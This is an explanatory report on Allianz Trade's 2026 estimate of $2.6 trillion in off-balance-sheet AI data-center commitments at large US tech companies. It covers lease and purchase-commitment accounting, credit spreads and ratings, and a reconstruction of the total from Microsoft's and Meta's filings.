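# Allianz Trade's 2026 estimate of $2.6 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI commitments at big US tech companies

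## What Allianz Trade reported in September 2026

In September 2026 Allianz Trade, a credit insurer in the German group Allianz, published a study of how eight large US technology companies are paying for artificial intelligence. The eight are Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet (Google's owner), Amazon, Meta (Facebook's owner), Nvidia, Oracle and SpaceX. AI models run in data centers, which are buildings full of specialized computers that need a lot of electricity. Companies increasingly pay for these centers with borrowed money and long-term contracts.

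Some of what these companies owe is recognized debt, which is borrowing recorded as a liability in their accounts. Allianz Trade is more concerned about off-balance-sheet commitments. These are signed promises to make future payments that a company has not yet recorded as liabilities, though it may disclose them in the notes to its accounts. A typical example is a lease on a data center that is still under construction. According to Allianz Trade, such commitments grew within a year from $573 billion to about $2.6 trillion, mostly for data centers, power and AI infrastructure. The companies' long-term debt rose by 86 percent in the 12 months to mid-2026. Allianz Trade still considers a default unlikely, but it argues that people who lend to these companies earn too little for the risk they take.

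### The paper and the press releases

Ludovic Subran, Alexander Hirt, Ziqi Ye and Maximilian Bong-Maurer, all of Allianz Investment Management, wrote the paper. Two nearly identical summaries are online, Allianz's *The (A)iceberg beneath tech debt* and Allianz Trade's *The (A)Iceberg Beneath* (2026), the second dated 10 September. Two press releases with $2.6 trillion in their headlines came out the next morning. ACREDIA (2026), an Austrian credit insurer that presented the study jointly with Allianz Trade, issued one from Vienna. Allianz Trade issued the other, *KI-Boom auf Pump* ("AI boom on credit"), from Hamburg.

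The two summaries do not contain that figure. In a question-and-answer page on its website, Allianz puts the eight companies' off-balance-sheet commitments at "more than $1 trillion", which is consistent with $2.6 trillion but far below it. *Verborgen AI-schuldenberg vergroot risico voor Nederlands pensioengeld*, an article on the Dutch investment site Analist.nl about the danger to Dutch pension money, attributes the rise from $573 billion to nearly $2.6 trillion to five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), and only the 86 percent rise in debt to all eight. The total therefore depends on which companies and contracts are included.

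The Hamburg headline and the two summaries use the word "hidden" for the debts. The word needs some qualification, because many of these commitments appear in the companies' filings, though not in the debt totals that most people look at. Allianz also describes leases that turn "from disclosed commitments to recognized debt" on a fixed schedule through 2031.

### Why a credit insurer studies borrowers

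Trade-credit insurance protects a business whose customers do not pay their bills. The Association of British Insurers describes it as cover for products and services with payment due within 12 months. Suppose a manufacturer sells $2 million of cooling equipment to a data-center builder and allows 90 days for payment. The insurer checks the builder's finances and sets a credit limit, say $1.5 million, which is the most it will pay out on that customer. If the builder goes bankrupt before the bill is due, the insurer covers the loss up to the limit and the manufacturer bears the rest. The insurer keeps monitoring the builder and can lower the limit if the builder's finances worsen.

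Most of a trade credit insurer's work is monitoring its customers' customers. According to Allianz Trade's *Trade Credit Insurance*, the premium is often below 0.5 percent of the seller's turnover. At that rate, a manufacturer with sales of $100 million would pay at most $500,000 a year, and the single failed customer in the example would cost the insurer three years of premiums. Allianz Trade (2025) gives its share of the world market as 34 percent, so it has a great many of these companies to monitor. Some of them depend on the AI build-out. In *The AI boom*, a guide to which companies a bust would hurt most, Allianz Trade mentions more than 1,000 analysts who monitor AI-related risk. It ranks the tech giants as the safest because they could absorb a $50 billion loss, whereas a $5 billion loss might put a smaller specialist out of business.

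The September paper, however, is about bonds and was written by staff in a different part of the group, Allianz Investment Management, which directs how the premiums collected by Allianz's insurance companies are invested. Subran has been Allianz's chief investment officer since January 2025 and is also its chief economist. Allianz's *Our Team* lists researchers from both Allianz Trade and the investment arm. The paper therefore comes from an investor with its own money at stake as well as from an insurer of invoices.

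### Balance sheets, bonds and the price of credit risk

The SEC, the US securities regulator, defines a balance sheet as a list of what a company owns and owes at a fixed point in time. A company with $100 billion of buildings, computers and cash and $30 billion of debt has $70 billion left over for its shareholders. If it signs a lease today on a data center that opens in 2028, its reported debt may stay at $30 billion until the building is ready, even though it has already committed to paying the rent.

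A bond is a loan that investors can trade. The SEC's *What Are Corporate Bonds?* gives the example of a ten-year bond with a face value of $1,000 and a 4 percent coupon, the fixed rate of interest. The holder receives $40 a year and the $1,000 back at the end, so anyone who buys the bond for $1,000 earns a yield of 4 percent. These payments don't change with the bond's market price, so the yield always moves in the opposite direction from the price. If the price drops to $900, a new buyer earns 5.31 percent.

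The credit spread is the extra yearly interest investors demand for the borrower's risk, over a risk-free rate that is usually the yield on US government bonds. It is measured in basis points, or hundredths of a percentage point. If the government pays 3.25 percent for ten years and the company in the SEC's example pays 4 percent, the spread is 75 basis points. If investors then become more worried about the company and demand a spread of 125 basis points while the government's rate stays the same, the bond has to yield 4.5 percent, so its price falls from $1,000 to about $960. The holder has lost about $40, equal to a year's interest, even though the company hasn't missed a payment.

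In *Credit risk relocated, not removed*, Subran, Ye and Hernandez Ortiz looked at investment-grade dollar bonds, which rating agencies consider more likely to be paid on time. They estimated in July 2026 that a total yield near 5.2 percent could largely offset the effect on bondholders of spreads widening by 30 to 50 basis points. The spread alone would offset a widening of only about 10 basis points, which they regard as normal volatility.

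Credit default swaps (CDS) provide another measure of the same risk. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller pays out if a named borrower defaults. Allianz puts the average fee for its eight companies at about 50 basis points in 2026, up from about 22 a year earlier. At those rates, the yearly fee to insure $10 million of their debt rose from around $22,000 to $50,000. If lenders recover 40 cents on the dollar after a default, as is commonly assumed, a fee of 50 basis points corresponds to a default chance of roughly 0.8 percent a year, or 4 percent over five years. The true odds are probably lower, since sellers want a profit for bearing the risk.

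For comparison, Econbrowser's *Insurance for AI Hyperscaler Debt, et al* (2026) quotes an October article from *The Economist* on CoreWeave, a smaller company outside the eight that rents out data-center capacity. Swap prices implied a more than 60 percent chance that CoreWeave would fail to service its debts within five years, and its five-year bond yielded 15 percent. But swap prices also respond to factors other than the odds of default. In *Financing the AI infrastructure boom*, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, attributes the rise in swap prices for hyperscalers, the companies that run very large cloud data centers, to both the volume of new borrowing and doubt about whether the projects will pay.

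Rating agencies sell opinions on the same question and express them as letter grades. The scale in Moody's *Credit ratings* runs from Aaa, for the least risk, through Aa, A and Baa down to C. Each letter grade is a category. Baa is the lowest investment-grade category, and Moody's sees "substantial credit risk" in the next one down, Ba. From Aa to Caa, the agency also adds a 1, 2 or 3 to show whether a borrower is at the top, middle or bottom of its category. Each step on this finer scale is a notch, and Atlas Magazine's *Moody's ratings* counts 21 of them. A company that slips from A1 to A2 has lost one notch. A drop from A2 to Baa2 is a whole category, or three notches.

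Allianz Trade uses the word "notch" loosely. It writes that off-balance-sheet commitments lower the companies' credit quality in its models by "one to two notches" on average, and gives Microsoft's move from Aaa to A as an example. That move is two rating categories, which is at least four notches on Moody's scale.

### Why shareholders and lenders face different odds

Shareholders own whatever a company has left after it has paid everyone else, and that amount has no upper limit. Bondholders receive only interest and principal, however profitable the company becomes. In return, the company must pay them on time whether or not it pays a dividend, and their claims rank ahead of the shareholders' in a bankruptcy.

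In a simple example, an AI project costs $100 billion. Shareholders put in $60 billion and lenders put in $40 billion for one year at 5 percent interest, so the lenders are owed $42 billion at the end.

| Value of the project after a year | Lenders receive | Shareholders keep |
|---|---|---|
| $200 billion | $42 billion | $158 billion |
| $100 billion | $42 billion | $58 billion |
| $30 billion | $30 billion | nothing |

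If the project doubles in value, the shareholders gain $98 billion and the lenders $2 billion. If it fails badly, the lenders lose a quarter of their money.

More borrowing makes the bad outcomes worse for existing lenders. Say the company borrows another $40 billion on the same terms, spends it on equipment that turns out to be worthless, and ends the year with $60 billion. Without the second loan, the first lenders would have received their $42 billion in full. Now lenders who are owed $84 billion must share $60 billion, and each gets about 71 cents on the dollar. Landlords and suppliers can also have claims on that money. A company may owe money to many parties besides its bondholders, as the SEC points out, and some of them may have equal or higher claims. This is why a bondholder cares about a lease or a power contract that does not yet count as debt.

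Allianz writes that equity "captures the upside" while credit "absorbs the loss if it fails". The second half overstates the lenders' risk, because shareholders absorb losses first. In the table, they lose everything before lenders lose anything. Recognized debt at these companies is between 0.2 and 6.8 percent of the market value of their assets, so shareholders can absorb very large losses. But lenders get no share of any success to offset a rare disaster.

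Allianz Trade says creditors receive "under 1% p.a. on 5-year bonds and around 2% on 10-year" for carrying that risk. These figures only make sense as the spread, because ordinary investment-grade dollar bonds yielded about 5 percent in total, but Analist.nl took them to be the bonds' whole return.

If default really is remote, a spread of nearly 1 percent more than covers the expected loss from it, so the case that bondholders are underpaid has to rest on something else. Over five years, a 1 percent spread brings in $50 on a $1,000 bond, while a default costs the lender $600 if it recovers 40 cents on the dollar. The lender therefore breaks even if about one such bond in twelve defaults within the five years, which would be a surprisingly high rate for companies this strong.

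### Falling prices before default

Allianz Trade concludes that default remains a distant prospect for these companies. The nearer danger is that spreads will gradually widen, lowering the market value of the companies' bonds, as commitments turn into recognized debt and investors reassess the borrowers. Spreads have already more than doubled in a year, and Allianz Trade considers that this reflects only part of the new burden. Michael Kolb, the chief executive of ACREDIA, described the central danger for investors as a continuing revaluation, in which bonds lose market value even though the companies keep meeting their obligations. Johan Geeroms, who directs risk underwriting for Allianz Trade in the Benelux countries, likewise told Dutch readers that nobody is predicting that the companies will run into payment trouble tomorrow.

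Wider spreads hurt some bondholders more than others. An investor who bought the ten-year bond at $1,000 and can hold it to maturity will collect every coupon and the full $1,000, however much the price changes before then. An investor who has to sell in the third year, or report the bond at its market price, takes a loss when spreads widen.

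## Why signed commitments can stay off the balance sheet

Under US accounting rules, a company that signs a contract usually adds nothing to its balance sheet that day. It records a liability only once the other side has done its part, such as by lending it money or handing over a building. A company that orders $1 billion of chips for next year therefore has no liability yet, because it has received nothing and won't have to pay if the supplier never delivers.

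Some investors would prefer to see these commitments on the balance sheet, and a 2005 SEC staff report on off-balance-sheet arrangements gives the arguments for and against. A buyer with a binding fixed-price contract already bears many of an owner's risks, because it loses out if the goods fall in value before they arrive. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, therefore wanted companies to record every contract longer than a year as both an asset and a liability. Standard setters have almost always rejected this, though they have not always given a reason. The usual defense is that each side's duty depends on the other's, and that the asset and liability would cancel out if the goods are worth the agreed price. Recording both would then leave the company's net worth unchanged, but a lender also wants to know how much cash the company has promised to pay.

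### Orders for chips, power and computing

A purchase commitment is a binding contract to buy goods or services later. Suppose a company orders $6 billion of chips in 2026, for delivery in three equal batches in 2027, 2028 and 2029. None of this appears on its balance sheet at the end of 2026. When the first batch arrives, the company records $2 billion of equipment and a $2 billion bill, and the other $4 billion stays off the balance sheet. Paying the bill removes that liability. An order like this can use up a lot of cash without becoming long-term debt, unless the company borrows to pay for it. This is why Allianz's schedule of commitments turning into recognized debt consists of leases.

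Many long-term contracts are take-or-pay, so the buyer must pay for an agreed minimum even if it uses less. If a company commits to buy $1 billion of computing capacity a year for five years but needs only $600 million of it in the third year, it still pays $1 billion that year. The supplier can borrow against this dependable income. For the buyer, the contract is a fixed cost much like rent, but the buyer's balance sheet does not include payments for service the supplier has yet to provide.

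Some loss-making commitments are an exception. If a company has committed to buy inventory at a price that ensures a loss on resale, it must record the loss before delivery. The SEC's staff found in 2005 that companies applied this principle to other contracts only sporadically. An expert group at the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting standards, had twice considered the problem without reaching a consensus. Companies that had ordered more of something than they could use therefore had little guidance.

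A contract for computing can also be a lease, even if it isn't called one. Broadly, it is a lease if the customer controls a particular asset, such as a specific hall of servers, and a service if the supplier can provide the computing from any location it chooses. Companies judge this differently. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Craze Demands Lease Accounting Judgment Calls* (2026), PayPal includes data centers among its leases, while its competitor Block reports the cost of such third-party facilities as a product development expense.

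In the notes to their accounts, companies report purchase commitments less uniformly than leases. Sean (2026), in *Purchase Commitments, Explained*, found that Alphabet, Meta and Amazon do not count these commitments in the same way. CFO Dive reports that no specific disclosure requirement applies to power-purchase agreements, although companies generally have to describe major risks to their business.

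### A data-center lease from signature to first rent

The current lease standard, ASC 842, requires a tenant to put every lease longer than a year on its balance sheet. But the tenant does so only on the commencement date, when the landlord makes the property available, regardless of when the parties signed or when the rent begins. Deloitte's *8.4 Recognition and Measurement* gives the example of a retailer whose contract starts on June 30 but who gets the keys on March 1 to fit out the shop, so the lease starts on March 1 for accounting purposes.

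A data center tenant can wait years between signing a lease and receiving the building. Say a tenant signs a ten-year lease in June 2026 on a building still under construction. The landlord will hand it over on January 1, 2029, and the tenant will then install its computers. The rent is $1 billion a year, due every December 31 starting in 2029.

| Date | In the notes | On the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
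| End of 2026 and 2027 | $10 billion of payments on a lease not yet commenced | Nothing |
| January 1, 2029, at handover | $10 billion of payments, now listed by year | A liability of $7.7 billion and an asset of the same size |
| December 31, 2029, after the first payment | $9 billion of payments, listed by year | A liability of $7.1 billion |

The asset is the tenant's right to use the building. The liability is smaller than the total rent because the tenant records the present value of the payments, the amount that would cover them all if it earned interest until they were due. The example uses a 5 percent interest rate. In practice, the tenant uses the rate built into the lease or, if it can't readily work that out, the rate at which it could borrow.

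The $10 billion in the notes is 30 percent more than the liability that eventually appears on the balance sheet, so any total that adds up such leases at face value exaggerates the coming debt. The Federal Reserve published its own count of the tech companies' commitments in November and cautioned that the undiscounted figures were "not directly comparable" with debt, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

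Before the handover, the tenant must disclose any lease that creates significant rights and obligations. Deloitte's *Hindsight Is 2020* adds that the note must describe any part the tenant plays in designing or constructing the building. These notes can be brief. In the third quarter of 2025, Alphabet disclosed $42.6 billion of payments on leases not yet commenced, up from $23.9 billion a quarter earlier, according to *Moody's flags $662 billion risk at the heart of the data center* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The leases were to start between 2025 and 2031 and run for one to 25 years. Investors could see from this that the commitments had grown by almost 80 percent in three months, but not how much of the total would start in each year.

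If a tenant expects a lease to cost more than it is worth, it may have to record a loss even before the handover, under the general rules on uncertain losses. The FASB deliberately left these rules outside the lease standard. Deloitte tells companies to consult the rules and their accounting advisers.

### Short leases and the guarantees that come with them

Suppose the tenant in the example signs for five years instead of ten, with an option to renew for another five at the same rent. It must count the second five years only if it is "reasonably certain" to renew, which Moody's (2026), in *Hyperscalers' reported AI-related lease commitments may understate economic risk*, interprets as a probability above 70 percent. If the tenant is less sure than that, it will list $5 billion of payments in the notes rather than $10 billion, and record a liability of $4.3 billion at handover rather than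 $7.7 billion, even if it later renews and stays for ten years.

US data-center leases used to run for 10 to 15 years. AI has shortened them because the main equipment in these buildings has a useful life of only four to six years. When a lease comes up for renewal, the tenant has to decide whether to keep paying rent and whether to fill the building with new chips, which are the larger expense. The tenant may not get the building until two or three years after signing. Moody's accepts that a company in this position can justifiably say it isn't reasonably certain to renew.

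This is a problem for the landlord, who has borrowed heavily to build a specialized building and may lose the tenant long before the loan is repaid. A common solution is a residual value guarantee, in which the tenant promises to cover the shortfall if the building is worth less than an agreed sum when the lease ends. Suppose the tenant guarantees $8 billion and leaves after five years. If the landlord sells the building for $5 billion, the tenant pays the landlord $3 billion. If the building sells for $8 billion or more, the tenant owes nothing. The tenant also owes nothing at that point if it renews the lease.

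Companies generally record a financial guarantee at its fair value from the start. But when a lease includes a residual value guarantee, the tenant records an expected payout only when it is "probable". The lease must be likely to end, and the building must be likely to be worth less than the guaranteed sum at that point.

The rules on renewals and guarantees can keep both obligations off the balance sheet even when the tenant is certain to face one of them. Suppose the tenant thinks it has a 60 percent chance of renewing. That is not reasonably certain, so it omits the second five years of rent. A 40 percent chance of moving out is not probable, so it omits the guarantee too. Renewing would add $5 billion of rent for five more years in the building. Moving out would mean a $3 billion payout if the building sold for $5 billion, and the tenant would get nothing in return. Weighted by the odds,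 the expected cost is $4.2 billion, none of which is on the balance sheet.

Meta has such an arrangement for its data center in Louisiana, with four-year leases and a guarantee that starts at about $28 billion. Meta judged that a payout was not probable, so it recorded no liability. Rating agencies disagree about whether to treat such commitments as debt. S&P adds nothing to Meta's debt for the guarantee because an independent appraisal valued the building well above the guaranteed sum, according to IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026). Moody's has said it may add the likely rent or payout to its own measure of debt. S&P's approach is reasonable as long as the appraisal holds, but an AI slump could make tenants leave and buildings lose value at the same time.

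### Who has to report a vehicle's debt

The landlord in these deals may be a special-purpose vehicle, a separate company that owns a single project and borrows against its income. A tech company that controls the vehicle must consolidate it, which means adding all of the vehicle's assets and debts to its own balance sheet.

Control of an ordinary company usually means holding a majority of the votes. Votes are a poor guide to who controls a vehicle whose founders fixed its activities in advance, so accountants apply a different test to what they call variable interest entities. A company consolidates one of these if it both has power over the activities that most affect the entity's financial results and stands to bear losses or receive benefits that could be significant to the entity.

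For example, a vehicle might raise $9 billion from bonds and $1 billion from its owners to build a data center. An investment fund owns 80 percent of the vehicle, and a tech company owns the other 20 percent, rents the building and guarantees its value. The guarantee exposes the tech company to large losses, so the accounting depends on who makes the main decisions. If the fund sets the budget and decides what to do with the building when the tenant leaves, the tech company reports its $200 million stake and, after the handover, its lease. If the tech company makes those decisions, it must report all $9 billion of bonds on its balance sheet and can't report only part of the debt.

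Real contracts divide these powers in complicated ways. Iacone (2026), in *Big Tech AI Spree Revives Accounting Devices That Toppled Enron*, reports that Alphabet and Meta have both used such entities, and describes deciding whether to consolidate them as one of the most difficult judgment calls in accounting. Meta's auditor, EY, approved the company's decision to leave the Louisiana vehicle off its balance sheet but listed it as a critical audit matter. IFR quotes EY as finding the assessment "especially challenging".

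### From Enron to the current rules

The test for vehicles no longer relies on votes because of Enron, the energy company that went bankrupt in 2001. At the time, a company could generally keep a vehicle off its balance sheet if an outsider held voting control and had put in money worth 3 percent of the vehicle's assets. For the $10 billion data center above, that would have been $300 million. The SEC's staff, drawing on the work of Enron's bankruptcy examiner, wrote that Enron would have reported $22.1 billion of debt for 2000, rather than $10.2 billion, without its various accounting techniques. On November 19, 2001, Enron filed accounts showing about $13 billion of debt and told its bankers that it owed about $38 billion.

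Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In 2003, the FASB replaced the old test for when a company must consolidate a vehicle. That same year, the SEC began to require a table of contractual obligations in annual reports, which listed debt, leases and purchase orders together. In 2009, the FASB made power over the vehicle central to its consolidation test.

The act also ordered the study that the SEC's staff published in 2005. Leases were one of its main subjects. Under the rules of the time, a tenant had to record a lease as a liability if, for example, the present value of the payments was at least 90 percent of the property's value, so a lease at 89 percent could stay off the balance sheet. An industry of lawyers, bankers and accountants designed leases to fall just short of the limits. From a sample of 200 companies, the staff estimated that the roughly 10,100 US-listed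 companies had about $1.25 trillion of lease payments and $725 billion of purchase commitments off their balance sheets, or about $2 trillion in total. Allianz Trade's $2.6 trillion covers only a handful of companies, although two decades of inflation account for part of the difference.

The staff recommended that the FASB reconsider the lease rules, and in 2016 it issued ASC 842, which listed companies have applied since 2019. Under ASC 842, tenants can no longer keep long leases off the balance sheet once they are using the property. But the standard did not change the treatment of leases before the handover or of purchase commitments, and the AI build-out has multiplied both.

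In November 2020, the SEC stopped requiring companies to include a table of contractual obligations, reasoning that most of the information was available elsewhere in their filings. Companies must still discuss their material cash needs under known contracts, but they can choose the format. An investor who wants one total may now have to add up figures from several notes.

Regulators returned to the subject in 2026. In April, the FASB began a research project on data-center investments and private credit, which may lead it to propose improvements to its standards. In May, Sheri York, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, told a conference that SEC staff were receiving many questions about data-center financing. A single deal can fall under several accounting rules, and York said investors benefit when they can see how the deal fits together (Iacone, 2026, *SEC Calls for Clear Disclosure About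 AI Data Center Financing*).

In August, the SEC said that many bonds backed by data centers do not need the disclosures and investor protections that apply to similar securities (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Exempts Data-Center Bonds From Key Securitization Rules*). By November, the agency was scrutinizing what AI companies disclose, according to PYMNTS's *SEC's AI Disclosure Scrutiny Meets Growing Unease Over Infrastructure Financing* (2026). None of these steps changes when a tenant records a lease or a buyer records an order.

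### Are the commitments hidden?

Stanciuc (2026) called these commitments hidden before Allianz Trade did. The July article, *Big Tech is hiding $1.65tn in off-balance-sheet AI debt*, compared them to Enron's but made clear that they are legal. It quoted the analyst Gil Luria, who said Enron's crime was "hiding" its special-purpose vehicles, not having them.

David Gonzales, an accounting analyst at Moody's who co-wrote its report, also objected to the idea that the companies had avoided a liability. He told *Fortune* that their leases not yet commenced were "yet to be on the balance sheet". The companies will record the debt when they receive the buildings. The amounts are already in the notes to the financial statements, so "hidden" is the wrong word for these leases.

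But Gonzales was more critical of the Meta deal, with its short leases and large guarantee. Gonzales told IFR that the accounting is "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction". In its report, Moody's asks for regular updates on how much a company expects to pay under such a guarantee, although the rules do not require them.

Deals with this problem seem to make up a small part of the total. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *How to Read an AI Headline*, rebuilt the Federal Reserve's figure of more than $3 trillion from the filings of seven companies. Most of it was the companies' own leases and orders, and about 4 percent was guarantees for other companies. That is still about $120 billion, and it can be hard to tell who would bear the loss. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, warned in November that this kind of opacity can make a market sell-off worse.

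The tenant with the five-year lease would disclose in its notes the $5 billion of rent for the first five years, the option to renew and the $8 billion guarantee. It would not have to disclose the 60 percent chance of renewal or the $5 billion resale price, and without those an investor could not work out the $4.2 billion that the tenant expects to pay.

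## How the $2.6 trillion was counted from company filings

US-listed companies publish one annual report (a 10-K) and three quarterly reports (10-Qs) each year. An outsider can try to rebuild a total like Allianz Trade's from the notes in these reports. The result will be approximate, because the summaries and press releases do not divide the $2.6 trillion by company or type of contract. Microsoft and Meta are a good place to start, since they account for almost half of the total on a broad count.

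### Which companies and contracts are in the total

ACREDIA gives the same totals for eight companies as Analist.nl gives for five. Both can be right only if Apple, Nvidia and SpaceX had almost no commitments in either year. That is hard to believe of Nvidia, which orders the chips it designs from outside manufacturers. One of the two texts probably lists the wrong companies for these figures. Allianz Trade's Hamburg release also refers to eight companies, but it is so similar to ACREDIA's that it adds little separate evidence.

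The "more than $1 trillion" figure on Allianz's website consists mostly of data-center leases that have not started and long-term contracts for computing or power. ACREDIA describes the $2.6 trillion more loosely, as covering data centers, energy supply and AI infrastructure, and Analist.nl also lists large quantities of chips. The larger total may therefore include equipment orders that the smaller one leaves out, but Allianz does not explain the difference.

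The "mid-2026" count combines figures from different dates. Microsoft's and Meta's figures are for June 30, but Oracle's financial year ends on May 31. Meta's filings show that commitments can change a lot in a month at the current pace.

Allianz's schedule for when leases become debt runs through 2031, and Analist.nl also reports that the new capacity will arrive between 2027 and 2031. But some of the leases in the companies' mid-2026 filings start later, in 2033 for Microsoft and 2036 for Meta.

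### Microsoft

Microsoft (2026) still includes a table of contractual obligations in its 10-K for the year to June 2026, although the SEC no longer requires one. The table lists $743.8 billion of future payments, only part of which is off the balance sheet. A single line for all leases, $443.5 billion, combines those in use with those that have not begun.

BTW Media, a technology news site, reports the missing figure from elsewhere in the filing, which lists $329.1 billion of leases that had not yet started. The $443.5 billion almost certainly includes them. A year earlier, Microsoft (2025) reported $86.0 billion of remaining payments on leases already in use and another $92.7 billion of leases that had not started. Even if all of those had started, the total would have been less than $180 billion. Subtracting $329.1 billion from $443.5 billion leaves $114.4 billion for leases in use, a plausible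 increase from $86.0 billion.

| Microsoft's future payments, June 30, 2026 | Amount | On the balance sheet? |
|---|---|---|
| Repayment of bonds | $46.1 billion | Yes |
| Interest on bonds | $25.6 billion | Not until it accrues |
| Leases in use | $114.4 billion | Yes, at present value |
| Leases not yet commenced | $329.1 billion | No |
| Construction | $34.6 billion | No |
| Other purchase commitments | $194.1 billion | No |

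The last three rows add up to about $558 billion of off-balance-sheet commitments. Adding the $329.1 billion to Microsoft's own table would count those leases twice.

The commitments in these rows fall due at very different times. Microsoft's purchase commitments are mostly for data centers and include open purchase orders and take-or-pay contracts. It must pay $169.0 billion of them, or 87 percent, by June 2027, but only 7 percent of its lease payments are due by then. Allianz writes that all such commitments "behave like debt", which is a fair description of a 20-year lease. An order for servers that will be delivered and paid for within months is more like an item in next year's investment budget that the company can no longer cut.

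According to BTW Media, certain arrangements still depend on contractual conditions, so some of the $329.1 billion in leases may never begin.

### Meta

Meta's commitments are larger than Microsoft's. Arkolith's *Meta's $279B AI Leases Test the Balance Sheet* cites the 10-Q that Meta filed on July 30, which lists $279.0 billion of leases that have not yet started and $349.3 billion of other contracts that Meta cannot cancel. Together they total $628.3 billion. The leases are mostly for data centers, space in other companies' data centers and network infrastructure, and run for up to 30 years.

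Three months earlier, Meta's total was $420.6 billion. *Commitments and Contingencies* (2026), a note to its March accounts, lists $182.9 billion of leases that had not yet started and $237.7 billion of other commitments. Meta therefore added a net $208 billion in one quarter, about a tenth of the increase that Allianz Trade reports for the whole group over a year.

In July, after the quarter ended, Meta signed about $68 billion of additional data-center leases, due to begin in 2027 and 2028. Its 10-Q for the June quarter discloses these leases but leaves them out of the June 30 total. Including them would raise Meta's total for leases not yet commenced by about 24%, to about $347 billion.

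Much of the $349.3 billion is for computing capacity in other companies' clouds, according to BTW Media, which creates a risk of counting the same data center twice. If Meta agrees to buy $10 billion of computing from Oracle, and Oracle signs a $6 billion lease on a building to supply it, a total for both companies includes $16 billion, even though Oracle plans to pay the rent out of Meta's money. Both commitments are real, and Oracle still owes the rent if Meta doesn't pay. But together the two companies owe outsiders only the $6 billion in rent, so the total overstates what they owe outsiders by $10 billion.

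BTW Media also points out that a signed lease doesn't guarantee a working data center. Late transformers, grid connections or permits can delay the start, and Meta does not disclose in aggregate how well its contracts protect it. Delays would also postpone when a lease is recognized as debt.

### What remains for the other companies

Microsoft and Meta alone had about $1.19 trillion of commitments in mid-2026, counting leases, construction and purchases. Allianz's smaller figure for all eight companies is therefore either a very loose lower limit or a count of fewer kinds of contract.

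Subtracting $1.19 trillion from $2.6 trillion leaves about $1.41 trillion. If the Dutch list of five companies is right, Alphabet, Amazon and Oracle share this remainder and average $471 billion each, a little less than Microsoft's total. If the total covers eight companies, six share the remainder and average $236 billion each.

Either average is possible, so this calculation doesn't show which list is correct. In September 2025 Alphabet had only $42.6 billion of leases that had not yet started. For Alphabet to come near $471 billion, most of its share would have to be either other purchases or leases signed since that date.

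### How fast the commitments grew

Allianz Trade's total multiplied by 4.5 within a year. The companies' own figures show rapid growth too, although they cover different periods.

| Commitment | Earlier figure | Later figure | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, leases not yet commenced | $92.7 billion (June 2025) | $329.1 billion (June 2026) | 255 percent in a year |
| Meta, leases not yet commenced | $182.9 billion (March 2026) | $279.0 billion (June 2026) | 53 percent in three months |
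| Meta, other commitments | $237.7 billion (March 2026) | $349.3 billion (June 2026) | 47 percent in three months |
| Alphabet, leases not yet commenced | $23.9 billion (June 2025) | $42.6 billion (September 2025) | 78 percent in three months |

Only the Microsoft figures span the same 12 months as Allianz Trade's. Microsoft's leases grew 3.6-fold, somewhat less than the group's total commitments. The three-month increases at Meta and Alphabet make the group's faster growth plausible. Meta's recent pace of 49 percent a quarter would multiply a total by almost five in a year. Oracle also had a strong reason to sign leases, because it needs data centers to fill its backlog of customer orders, which rose from $138 billion to $638 billion in the year to May 2026.

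The starting figure of $573 billion is harder to check. Microsoft's and Alphabet's leases account for $117 billion of it, which leaves $456 billion for the other companies' leases and all purchase commitments. If Allianz counted purchase commitments more fully in 2026 than in 2025, part of the growth would come from the change in method. The filings confirm a very steep rise in leases, but not the exact 4.5-fold increase in total commitments.

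### Why future payments overstate the debt

Suppose a company agrees to pay $5 billion a year for 20 years, or $100 billion in total. At 5 percent interest, the first payment, due in a year, is worth $4.76 billion today, and the last only $1.88 billion. The present value of all 20 payments is

5 × (1 − 1.05⁻²⁰) / 0.05 = 62.3,

or about $62 billion. The remaining $38 billion is in effect interest. With a rate of 4 percent the present value would be $68 billion, and with 7 percent it would be $53 billion.

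If the building takes three years to finish, so that the first payment is four years away instead of one, the value today falls further, from $62 billion to $54 billion. The length of the contract matters even more. At a 5 percent discount rate, five equal yearly payments are worth 87 percent of their total, while 30 are worth only 51 percent.

Microsoft's accounts for June 2025, for example, show $60.5 billion of payments left on its finance leases, the type that most resembles buying an asset with a loan. After subtracting $14.3 billion of interest, Microsoft recorded a liability of $46.2 billion, 24 percent less than the payments. For its other leases, known as operating leases, the reduction was 10 percent.

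Adding lease payments to a company's bonds also mixes two measures. The usual figure for bonds is the sum to be repaid, without future interest, whereas the total for lease payments includes interest. Microsoft's bonds would total $71.7 billion instead of $46.1 billion if future interest were included.

By a rough calculation, discounting might reduce Microsoft's $558 billion of commitments to $438 billion, nearly four-fifths of the original sum. If the future leases shrink by the same 24 percent as its finance leases did, Microsoft will record about $251 billion for them when they begin. With an average wait of three years and a rate of 5 percent, that is worth about $217 billion today. The construction and purchase commitments are mostly due within a year, so they shrink only slightly, from $229 billion to about $221 billion.

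If the whole $2.6 trillion had the same mix and timing, its present value would be about $2 trillion. The true figure could be lower, since Meta's leases run for up to 30 years and some begin as late as 2036. Allianz does not state in its summaries what discount rate it used, if any. Discounting alone is unlikely to explain the gap between its totals of $2.6 trillion and $1 trillion, because the smaller is only 38 percent of the larger.

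### The 86 percent rise in long-term debt

Long-term debt is borrowing due in more than a year. Allianz's 86 percent is the increase in the eight companies' combined long-term debt, so the largest borrowers influence it most. Increases at individual companies varied widely.

Meta's long-term debt was $83.7 billion at the end of June 2026, according to Meta (2026). The company had issued $24.9 billion of that in the previous three months, Fortune (2026) reported, and IESE, a Spanish business school, lists a $30 billion bond sale in October 2025. If Meta borrowed nothing else during the year and repaid nothing, its long-term debt nearly tripled from about $29 billion.

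Oracle began with much more debt and increased it more slowly. It reported $85.3 billion of long-term borrowing in May 2025 and $100.0 billion in November. According to IESE, it raised a further $30 billion in February 2026, but $5 billion of that was preferred stock, a type of share. Over the full financial year, Oracle sold $43 billion of bonds, while $5.7 billion of older borrowing stopped counting as long-term because it was coming due. That implies about $122 billion of long-term debt in May 2026, up 43 percent from a year earlier.

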